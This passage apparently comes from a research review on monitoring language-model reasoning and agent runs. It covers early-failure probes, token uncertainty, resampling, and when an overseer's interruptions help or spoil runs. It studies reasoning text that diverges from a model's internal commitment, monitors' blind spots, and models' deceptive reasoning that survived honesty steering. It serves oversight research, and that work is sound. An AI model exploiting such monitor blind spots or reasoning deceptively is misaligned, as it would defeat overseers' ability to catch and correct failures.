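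d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then forced the issue by running the model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. Their counts imply that about 23 per cent of the wrong answers became right and about 23 per cent of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was usually right would have lost accuracy. The result also concerns a second pass after a complete answer, whereas adding "wait" after a bad opening recovered little.

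### What reinforcement learning has changed

Doubts about self-correction go back to models that had no training in long reasoning. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* cites a 2023 paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, for the view that correction without outside feedback is fundamentally limited.

Training models to imitate corrections did not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes two failures that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2024. Models learned to correct the errors of the model that produced the training data but not their own, or they learned to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids the first failure because the model practises on text it has just written.

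In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models trained to think by reinforcement learning no longer made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. When models had to do all the additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If it never repaired an error, its error rate must have been no more than about 1 in 10,000 per step. But the test can't show whether GPT-5 rarely made errors or often repaired them, and additions are easier to split up than most long tasks.

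*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a trace ends correctly when it contains at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models. Even so, their recovery rate on visual puzzles was only 23 per cent. On two other benchmarks, thinking models recovered about as often as the ordinary ones and did better because they made fewer errors. On a logic benchmark, they recovered less often.

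Kang and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly improved the first answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers added 7.7 points, while later reflection added 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. However, their method counts only corrections made after the first candidate answer. If a model has learned to catch errors before it states any answer, the gain appears as a better first answer.

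The training also requires some existing reasoning ability. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct their errors in that language when trained with reinforcement learning.

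## What a monitor can tell before the trace ends

Models rarely correct their own errors on hard problems, so an overseer needs a monitor that can recognize a failing trace while the model is still writing it. Most studies rate monitors by AUROC. A score of 0.75 means that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen successful trace above a randomly chosen failed one three times out of four.

AUROC alone does not determine how many alarms will be false. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.75, its scores for successful and failing traces follow bell curves of equal width, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of successful traces. The monitor will then catch about 37 per cent of failing traces. If one trace in ten fails, fewer than three in ten alarms will be correct.

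### The limit on any early monitor

No monitor can rank attempts at the same problem better than V_k does, because everything it can read at step k, including the model's activations, depends on the text written so far, and the random draws that produce the rest haven't happened yet.

After step 1 of the cyclist example, every attempt has the same chance of success, so the best possible AUROC is 0.5. By the end of step 2, 90 of the 120 future failures have chosen the plain mean and 170 of the 180 future successes have chosen the other method. Ranking the attempts by method gives an AUROC of about 0.85, which no monitor could beat at that point.

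Kim and colleagues' results imply that the first 30 per cent of a trace settles about a third of the outcome. If V_0 is 0.5, even a perfect monitor would have an AUROC of only about 0.8 at that point, depending on how V_k varies between traces. A good monitor can therefore have a low AUROC early in a trace because the outcome is still open.

### Telling hard problems from bad attempts

A monitor can exceed this limit when a test mixes problems of different difficulty, because it can score well just by recognizing the hard ones. Bulut separates the two abilities by sorting the pairs of successes and failures behind an AUROC into pairs from the same problem and pairs from different problems:

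AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. It is usually tiny: with 100 problems and eight attempts at each, it is at most 0.01. A monitor that always identified the better of two attempts at the same problem, but did no better than chance when comparing attempts at different problems, would therefore have a pooled AUROC of no more than 0.505. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC gives no direct evidence of whether the monitor can tell better attempts from worse ones at the same problem.

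Problem difficulty alone can produce very high scores. A method Bulut based only on other attempts at the same problem reached 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's answers, even though it used just one other attempt for 92 per cent of the problems. The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA Diamond, with 256 attempts per question by Llama 3.3 70B. Published scores for probes of internal activations range from 0.79 to 0.95.

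The early probe that Bulut rebuilt comes from Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within them, and its within-problem score stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The score across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16, which suggests that the probe relied on information about the prompt that fades as the model writes.

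A monitor can tell nothing about an attempt after four tokens, which is unsurprising because four tokens rarely determine much. It is worrying that the pooled score still looked so good.

Some information about the attempt exists early on. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, three of the probes distinguished successes from failures after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of those three problems, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

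Probes may also work better later in a trace, at points where the model states an intermediate answer, in larger models, or outside mathematics. In a separate test on two small models, adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a measure of difficulty raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test does not rule out a useful gain.

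An overseer can use a measure of difficulty to decide which tasks to watch closely. The measure can't help the overseer choose between continuing and restarting, because that choice depends on whether V_k has fallen below V_0 on this attempt.

### Token uncertainty

The signal that takes the least compute is the model's uncertainty about each token. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, measured it in five ways, including the entropy of the token probabilities and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, and compared each early window with the full trace.

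The metric for the classifier was PR-AUC, which summarizes how well a monitor catches failures without raising false alarms. A monitor that assigns random scores gets a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate.

The tests covered 23 configurations, most of which paired one model with one benchmark. In 14, an early window predicted failure better than the full trace. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure and attribute it to the model settling on a wrong path early, so that later tokens only dilute the signal. They call the other nine persistent uncertainty, in which signs of failure accumulate and the full trace should predict failure best.

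The predictions held in 20 of the 23 configurations, but 14 of those 20 were guaranteed by how the configurations were classified. A configuration counted as committed if an early window beat the full trace, which was also what the prediction said would happen in committed configurations. Picking the best of several windows makes it more likely that one will beat the full trace by chance. The clearest cases are the few in which the confidence interval excluded zero, such as Gemma 4 31B on coding problems. Across the committed configurations, the average gain in PR-AUC was only 0.013.

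The score can fall after an early peak even if the model hasn't committed itself. The full trace includes all the information in the early window, but averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short burst of uncertainty near the start. Each question had only one answer, so λ was zero and the classifier may have been detecting hard questions. The safer conclusion is that, in the committed configurations, a monitor based on token uncertainty loses little by reading only the opening.

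### Why majority voting misses some failures

Majority voting samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. It works well when wrong attempts scatter over many answers. If most attempts go wrong in the same way, the vote returns that wrong answer, and the high agreement makes it look reliable. ProRL's locked geometry problem, with its one recurring wrong answer, is an example.

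Thoria and colleagues argue that committed failures are of this kind. But a model can commit early in each trace and still commit to different paths in different traces. The answers would then vary, and voting would work. Voting fails only if the model keeps taking the same wrong path, and a monitor can't tell that from a single trace.

The comparison of the two signals is small, covering three models with 15 answers to each GPQA Diamond question. Agreement between answers predicted failure much better than token uncertainty did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Adding uncertainty to agreement raised the PR-AUC by 0.026 for the model with committed failures, and by 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with persistent uncertainty. If uncertainty mainly caught the failures that voting misses, the gain should have been largest for the first model. But none of the gains was statistically significant,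 so the comparison is inconclusive.

Token uncertainty may still reduce the amount of sampling needed. For the model with committed failures, Thoria and colleagues could skip repeated sampling on the 30 per cent of questions where the first answer looked most certain and still catch nearly all the questions that voting got wrong. Voting got only 20 questions wrong, and skipping 30 per cent of questions at random would have missed about six of them.

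### Internal activations

Activations contain far more information than token probabilities. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had become less safe after training on mathematics and science problems. They gave the models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. A probe used the activations at the end of a sentence to predict whether the final response would be safe, meaning a refusal, or unsafe.

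The monitors' scores are F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On complete traces by a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 69, GPT-4.1-nano reading the text scored 52, and random guessing scored 27. In a smaller test, the probe also beat seven computer science students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they had learned to rely on surface features such as length. The text can also be misleading, since a model may call a request illegal in its trace and still end with detailed instructions.

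Chan and colleagues then applied the probe to unfinished traces. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They judge that reliable prediction requires about half the trace.

The score of 50 at the start can't depend on the reasoning, because the model has not written any yet. Much of the probe's success must therefore come from detecting which requests the model tends to refuse. The rise to 75 or 80 is better evidence that the probe detects something in the trace, but it is still uncertain, because the researchers trained the probe on complete traces and it may work less well on activations from the beginning.

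The F1 scores also treat safe responses as the positive class, because they were rarer. The scores therefore measure how well the probe finds refusals, but an overseer would mostly want to know how many harmful responses it misses. The tests covered only refusals, so they can't show whether a probe would give early warning of other behavior, such as deception.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also found that the activations of a model trained on arithmetic puzzles became more informative about whether the final answer would be correct as a trace went on. This held even among traces with at most eight backtracking steps. Any good monitor should improve in this way, because V_k itself moves towards 0 or 1.

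Trace length, like difficulty, is a simple explanation that a probe has to beat. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes with a rule that used only trace length. In a test that pooled different problems, both probes did worse than the rule in every run.

### Agreement among resampled continuations

Resampling gives a monitor direct evidence about a particular attempt. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut finished traces after 75 per cent of their tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it gave the same answer. Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 pairings of five models with four mathematics and science benchmarks. The rates ranged from 45 to 96 per cent for correct answers and from 14 to 62 per cent for wrong ones.

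They compared attempts only within the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. If r_C is the recurrence rate of correct answers and r_W that of wrong ones, a single regeneration gives

AUROC_within = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2

The values ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. In 15 of the 20 combinations, this signal was better than every alternative tested, including token confidence and the model's own rating of its answer.

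For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, Iwase and colleagues also tried earlier cuts. The table gives the share of answers that came back.

| Position of the cut | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong | FrontierScience-Olympiad, correct | FrontierScience-Olympiad, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% | 45.0% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 48.1% | 8.6% |
| 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 55.4% | 14.0% |

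Wrong answers become more fixed as a trace goes on, but most can still change quite late. In 17 of the 20 combinations, more than half of the wrong answers changed, on average, when the model rewrote only the last quarter of the trace.

However, the regenerated answers were correct about as often as the originals, as the martingale property predicts, so about as many traces went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

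For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, correct answers recur 66 per cent of the time on average, and wrong ones 22 per cent. If those rates hold for a problem the model solves half the time, 34 per cent of the right answers become wrong, so 34 per cent of the wrong answers must become right to keep the success rate at half. Another 22 per cent of the wrong answers recur, and the remaining 44 per cent turn into different wrong answers. A trace can therefore be likely to fail while the particular wrong answer it will give is still far from settled.

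Correct answers may recur more often partly because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Even if the prefix had no influence and the test compared two fresh attempts, the right answer would recur more often than a typical wrong one as long as it was more common. So the gap between r_C and r_W doesn't prove that correct reasoning is more stable.

The gap is still useful for voting. Iwase and colleagues give more weight to answers that recur, and work out when this helps in the simplest case, with only two possible answers. An ordinary majority vote over many attempts finds the right answer only if V_0 is above one half, but the weighted vote finds it if

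V_0 > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

The threshold falls to about 0.33 with the rates for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 at the 75 per cent cut. The method can't help with problems like the locked ones in ProRL, where the wrong answer recurs almost every time.

The test compares a new answer with the original one, so it requires a finished trace. An overseer could use it to hold back a doubtful answer, but not to avoid generating the tokens that led to it. To act earlier, the overseer would have to draw several continuations from the current prefix and compare them with one another, which would take much more compute.

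### When the answer forms before the text shows it

Some monitors read only the text, as they must when a provider gives no access to probabilities or activations. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tried to do this without trusting the content of the text. They labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, checking or backtracking, and looked for unusual patterns. The tasks were logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Wrong traces tended to cycle through the same operations more often than correct ones.

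The monitor flagged 80.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's wrong traces before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead. For Llama3-70B, it flagged only 35.7 per cent, and the typical lead was zero. Even the Llama3-8B result needs caution, because the monitor's score for that model rose above chance only near the end of the trace. Before that point, the monitor was probably about as likely to flag a sound trace as a failing one.

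Another problem for text-based monitors is that a model may keep deliberating in writing after it has internally settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, the study converted the model's activations into token probabilities, counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps.

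In 58.0 per cent of the mismatches, the text still read like reasoning, but the probability of the answer hardly changed. Much of this text seems to have had no effect on the outcome. When Li and colleagues replaced it with text from elsewhere, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

Three language models judged these traces from the text alone and put 82 per cent of the cases they inspected into a different category of mismatch. This suggests readers can't easily tell when the answer formed, but the disagreement is weak evidence because the categories overlap so much.

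The measure has a more serious limitation for an overseer, because it tracks only the correct answer. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, the probability of the correct one stays low and the correct answer doesn't appear in the text, so the measure counts the step as agreement. The study therefore shows little about when wrong answers form, which a monitor most needs to catch.

The text a model writes after settling on an answer can still be useful. *VERS* found that letting a model continue after its forced answers had stabilized still raised accuracy, and Li and colleagues do not conclude that long traces are useless. But a model's text can differ greatly from its internal commitment even when the model performs very well. On a planning benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model got 98.3 per cent of the answers right, but its text and its internal commitment matched on only a third of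 the steps. An overseer who waits for the text to state a decision may have much less of the trace left in which to act than the text suggests.

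## When an interruption helps more than it harms

When an alarm goes off before a trace ends, the overseer has to decide whether to interrupt. Interrupting can save a run that was about to fail, but it can also cause a run that would have succeeded to fail.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares these two effects by running each task twice, once with the agent alone and once with interventions. Each task then falls into one of four groups.

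| | Fails with interventions | Succeeds with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

Let N be the number of tasks. The agent's failure rate on its own is p = (A + C)/N, the recovery rate is r = C/(A + C), and the disruption rate is d = B/(B + D). The interventions gain C successes and lose B, so the success rate changes by

(C − B)/N = p·r − (1 − p)·d

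and it rises only if

p > d/(r + d)

If r and d are equal, interventions help more than they harm when the agent fails more than half the time. If d is three times r, that threshold rises to 75 per cent.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household chores by typing commands. The interventions recovered about 12 per cent of the runs that would have failed and disrupted about 56 per cent of those that would have succeeded. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82 per cent. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89 per cent of the time, so the expected change is

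0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045

or a gain of about 4.5 points. The interventions were more than four times as likely to spoil a good run as to rescue a bad one, and they still helped, because there were so few good runs to spoil.

The formula is arithmetic on the table, so it necessarily matches the runs that supplied its numbers. It can predict results on new tasks only if the pilot's rates hold there. On the full set of 202 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 94 per cent of the time. At that failure rate, the pilot's r and d would imply a gain of about 8 points, but the best setting gained 2.8, so the rule correctly predicted a gain but overestimated its size. One reason may be that a pilot this small estimates d poorly. At a success rate of 10.7 per cent, 50 tasks give about five successes per run. Three runs would give 16, and the standard error of d would still be about 12 points.

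### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The monitor in these tests was a "critic", a 0.6-billion-parameter model that estimated after each action how likely the task was to fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the estimate passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a generic warning to reconsider. The system could intervene up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the critic's raw estimates and with recalibrated ones, four settings in all.

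The table gives the success rates of three agents on ALFWorld, on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

| Benchmark and agent | Agent alone | Best of four settings | Worst of four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
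| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even in the best setting, the change ranged from a 30-point loss to a 2.8-point gain. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be noise. The gain is less certain because it is smaller than the roughly 4 points the test could reliably detect, and it is the best result from four settings. If the reported p-value of 0.014 doesn't already account for testing four settings, correcting for that would raise it to about 0.056.

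A high failure rate was not enough to make interventions helpful. Qwen-3-8B failed 81 per cent of the GAIA tasks on its own, but did worse with interventions in every setting. In a side test where it wrote software patches in a single attempt, it failed 90 per cent of the time, and neither response raised its success rate. When r is close to zero, the break-even failure rate is close to 100 per cent.

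With the critic running, the share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3 to 46 per cent. Qwen-3-8B sometimes failed to answer too. Asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, it answered correctly straight away when left alone. With the critic, an intervention prompted it to search, the search triggered another intervention, and it used up its steps without answering. According to Vasudev and colleagues, all the losses on HotPotQA came from runs like this one, in which the agent alone would have been right within its first step or two.

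The critic did this much damage despite an AUROC of 0.94. That score comes from 1,372 steps in only 21 test tasks, so much of it may reflect the difference between hard and easy tasks, a problem Bulut also found in probes. But a better critic would not have helped much. Perfect prediction would reduce d to zero and leave a gain of p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotPotQA by counting interventions only in runs that failed without them. The estimated gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax. For Qwen-3-8B, p is 0.43, so r is only about 0.18.

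They also varied the parts of the system, mostly with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where the agent alone scored 57 per cent:

- Changing the alarm threshold gave between 43 and 54 per cent.
- Intervening at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49 per cent, against 51 for the critic itself.
- Replacing the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen-3-8B from 49.7 to 54.0 per cent, but lowered MiniMax from 36.7 to 24.7.

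Differences of a few points mean little here, because the same critic setting that scored 51 per cent scored 54.7 in the main test. Still, no variant beat the agent alone, and the results with random interventions suggest that most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

Every intervention in the study used the small critic. Vasudev and colleagues also trained 14-billion-parameter critics, but they predicted failure slightly less well, probably because the training data covered so few tasks. Neither response described the agent's error, so a more specific correction, or a better place to resume from, might have a higher r or a lower d.

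### How much of r and d is chance

If an agent solves a task half the time, a second unassisted run will "recover" half of the first run's failures and "disrupt" half of its successes. These changes cancel out, so the measured change in overall success is still fair. But r and d both come out too high, and they vary with the agent's success rate, which may be another reason the pilot's rates did not carry over.

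Vasudev and colleagues report that picking the better of two finished runs, with perfect judgement, would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 57 to 68 per cent. If both were ordinary unassisted runs, the second succeeded where the first failed on about 11 of every 100 tasks. Interventions with perfect prediction would have rescued fewer than 8. Running the agent again was therefore at least as good as interrupting it, provided that the overseer can tell which answer is right and the first run did nothing irreversible.

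Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They started both branches of each run from the same state and had the model always pick its most likely next token, so the branches would have been identical without an intervention. The intervention was a "refresh", an extra command to look at the surroundings again. They tested it on 106 household tasks, both when the agent's latest observation was correct and when they had replaced it with one from two actions earlier.

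| Agent's latest observation | Runs rescued | Runs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 |
| Out of date | 17 | 10 |

The second row shows a net gain of 7 tasks, but the refresh changed the outcome of 27, so an overseer who saw only the average would miss most of its effect.

Some of the rescues may still have been luck. In a separate set of tasks with out-of-date observations, the refresh rescued ten runs, and a version that hid the new observation from the agent rescued eight of the same ten. If the new information seldom made the difference, shifting the agent onto another path may have been enough, and that can just as easily push a good run off course.

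### Teachers who already know the answer

The household agent's break-even point was high partly because the interventions gave it so little information. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the overseer has the right answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student working on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher, which had the reference solution, read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and could interrupt once with a message.

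The teacher models interrupted 90 per cent of the time. Among problems that the student would have solved alone, GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B on 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash interrupted only 13 per cent of the successful attempts in mathematics, but 74 per cent in code debugging. Teo and colleagues tried telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary in code debugging, but it made no difference. Most of the teachers held back only when they knew the outcome. When they were shown the complete attempt and whether it was right, the models interrupted fewer than 3 per cent of the successful ones.

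In a smaller comparison on 30 brain teasers, people interrupted 37 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, and the models interrupted 72 per cent.

Even so, the interruptions helped on balance. They turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4 per cent, a net gain of 20 points. The student alone was right 43 per cent of the time. If that also held for the attempts that the teachers interrupted, the interruptions corrected about 45 per cent of wrong answers (r) and spoiled about 13 per cent of right ones (d), which puts the break-even failure rate at about 22 per cent. The messages often came close to giving the answer. On the 30 brain teasers, 14 per cent of the models' messages gave the full solution and another 45 per cent nearly did.

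Few real overseers will see an r this high, because an overseer with the answer key would not need the student. The habit of interrupting good work is more likely to carry over to real overseers. These teachers were told to teach, which may have made them more eager to interrupt than a model told to supervise, but an overseer should still measure how often a model interrupts good runs before relying on its judgement.

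### When a failure costs only time

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) assigned penalties to both kinds of mistake for robots. They ran two robot-control models on simulated handling tasks and examined whether stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm would lower the total penalty for completing a task. Each reset adds 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt adds 0.1.

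With one of the control models, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed, or about 0.16 failures for every success. All the failures ran to the time limit of 220 steps, so stopping one at the very start saves 220 steps, worth 0.23 units. A false alarm costs about 1.24 units, because the robot has to reset and begin again. The savings and losses balance at a false-alarm rate of

0.16 × 0.23 / 1.24 ≈ 0.03

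Even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, interruptions would help more than they harmed only if they stopped no more than about 3 per cent of the good attempts. The limit was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent across both control models.

Real monitors have a lower break-even false-alarm rate. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's arm had stopped making progress. It caught 88 per cent of the failures, but on average only at step 133, which lowered the break-even rate to 1.0 per cent. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, although the researchers had set its threshold to give 5 per cent.

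Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of 15 comparisons showed a clearly lower cost from acting on the alarms than from never intervening. The detection scores were partly uninformative because every failure ended at the time limit, so counting steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. Acting on alarms showed signs of helping where failures were common. On deliberately weakened versions of the robot's control model, one type of monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34 per cent of attempts failed. A scripted response, in which the robot froze and pulled back before carrying on, also cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13.

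In this simulation, a failed attempt only wastes time, so a correct alarm saves at most about a quarter of the time a reset takes. That limit wouldn't apply to a robot that might crush someone's hand, because a correct alarm could also prevent an injury.

### When a failure costs more than a spoiled run

Let q be the chance that a run will fail given that the monitor has raised an alarm. Let H be the harm that the overseer avoids by rescuing a failing run, and C the cost of spoiling a good one. An intervention then gains q·r·H on average and loses (1 − q)·d·C, so the overseer should intervene if

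q·r·H > (1 − q)·d·C

Here r and d describe only the runs with an alarm. If H equals C and the alarm sounds on every run, q is the same as p and the formula reduces to the earlier rule. Rearranging it gives the odds of failure that an alarm has to reach:

q/(1 − q) > (d/r) × (C/H)

The hypothetical monitor from the discussion of early warnings has an AUROC of 0.75. If one trace in ten fails, about 29 per cent of its alarms are right. With the pilot's rates of r = 0.12 and d = 0.56, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if H is more than about 11 times C. For a wrong answer to a quiz question, H and C are about equal, so the overseer should leave the agent alone. If the failure would be a payment to a fraudster, H could easily be hundreds of times C, which would justify responding to the same alarm with the same clumsy intervention.

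For safety failures r also has to mean something else. Vasudev and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent completes the task. An overseer who wants to stop an agent from leaking a password needs only to make sure that the leak doesn't happen. Blocking the action does that every time, so r is 1. It also costs every good run its action, so d is 1 too, and the rule becomes

q > C/(H + C)

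Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of these while raising false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless actions. The probability that a flagged action is harmful, q, is then only about 0.8 per cent. If a harmful action is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one, the overseer should block whenever q is above 0.1 per cent, so it should block every flagged action, though it should block none if the two are equally bad. By the same logic, MiniMax's tendency to give no answer after an intervention ruins a question-answering system but would end a dangerous run fairly safely.

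A large H does not justify every interruption. H is multiplied by r, so even a large H can't justify an intervention that fails to prevent the harm. Merrill and Srivastava's steering towards honesty, for example, left most of the deception in place. C can also be large, for instance if the overseer stops an agent halfway through moving a company's database. If each alarm takes up a person's time, that time counts towards the right-hand side of the rule whether or not the alarm is correct.

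Some systems already set their thresholds by the stakes. *AgentTether* (2026), a tool that monitors agents as they run, reacts most readily to destructive actions and least readily to ones that only gather information. Xiao and colleagues count a spoiled run twice as much as a rescued one, using a penalty of 2 that corresponds to C/H. The resulting policy refreshed the agent's view in only 16 per cent of 300 test runs. It rescued 11 runs and spoiled 2, raising the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent. For a dangerous action, the penalty should be far below 1.

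### Alarms that do not measure what the rule needs

The rule depends on the chance that the run will fail, but many monitors report something else, such as an error in the latest step. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents repaired 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Wang and colleagues saw less repair in multi-agent systems, but they studied only failed runs. A detector that was right about every error would therefore often raise an alarm during runs that were about to recover. Repair did not guarantee success, since agents completed 60 per cent of their tasks when they fixed all their errors, compared with 21 per cent when they fixed none. Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any runs, so their data help estimate q but not r or d.

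The recovery rate also varies from one alarm to the next. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks to a chosen point and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting, all from the same state. Among states where a monitor put the risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and quitting in 48 per cent. In the second group, the task could usually no longer be completed, so handing over would have wasted the expert's time. The risk score could not separate the two groups, and recalibrating it would not help, because recalibration changes the scores but not their order.

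Training a predictor on the results of intervening worked much better than training it on failure. With everything else the same, the average loss compared with always choosing the best option fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where a success is worth 1 and quitting is worth 0. Zhang and colleagues then tried a controller trained this way on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
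|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over when it looks likely to help | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The second policy used fewer handovers and completed more tasks, though some of its advantage may come from better decisions about when to quit. The benefit also depends on having a strong intervention available. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the only available intervention was to have the same model check its own work, choosing more carefully when to intervene helped very little.

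## Choosing the moment to step in

Waiting makes a monitor more confident, but it can also make a failing run harder to rescue. After a late warning, the model has fewer steps left to correct the error and more text that builds on it. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, for example, a stronger model rescued wrong traces less often when it continued from a late cut than from an early one.

Suppose an overseer appends a warning after every alarm, and can set the monitor to raise its alarms early, halfway through or late. The timing doesn't change the number of alarms, and the warning always spoils 30 per cent of the good runs it interrupts (d = 0.3). Later alarms have a higher q, the share that are right, but a lower recovery rate r. As in the break-even rule, H is the harm a rescue avoids and C is the loss from a spoiled run. The average value of an alarm is then q·r·H − (1 − q)·d·C. All the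 numbers are invented.

| Time of the warning | q | r | Net gain if H = C = 1 | Net gain if H = 10 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.99 |
| Middle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 2.71 |
| Late | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 1.32 |

When a failure (H) matters as much as a spoiled run (C), the middle warning is best, because the early one interrupts too many good runs and the late one rescues too few bad ones. The early warning is best once H is more than about 2.1 times C. When H is much larger than C, spoiled runs hardly matter, and the best moment is the one with the highest q·r, the share of alarms that end in a rescue. The late warning is best only when H is less than about 0.4 times C.

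### The first irreversible action

Reasoning has no effect outside the model until the model acts or answers. A trace may contain a plan for deleting a database, but the database is safe until the model issues the command. The latest an overseer can step in is therefore just before the first irreversible action, or before the answer if the answer itself would do the harm. Until then, waiting uses only tokens and time, and the overseer can hold the action while the monitor reads the whole trace.

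An agent alternates between reasoning and acting, so an overseer faces a new deadline before every risky action. The agent can repeat or ignore a web search, but it can't unsend an email. It matters little what percentage of the trace comes before the deadline. The deceptive junctures that Merrill and Srivastava found came late in the reasoning, but before the model had told anyone anything, so a check at the end of the reasoning would have been in time.

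Rollback changes the calculation too, because it separates the time of detection from the place of repair. In the example, r falls over time because the warning leaves the error where it is. If the overseer deletes the text back to an early point instead, the chance of recovery depends mainly on that point. Suppose a late alarm, with q = 0.9, triggers a rollback that restores the early recovery rate of 0.7. At equal stakes the net gain is then

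0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.60

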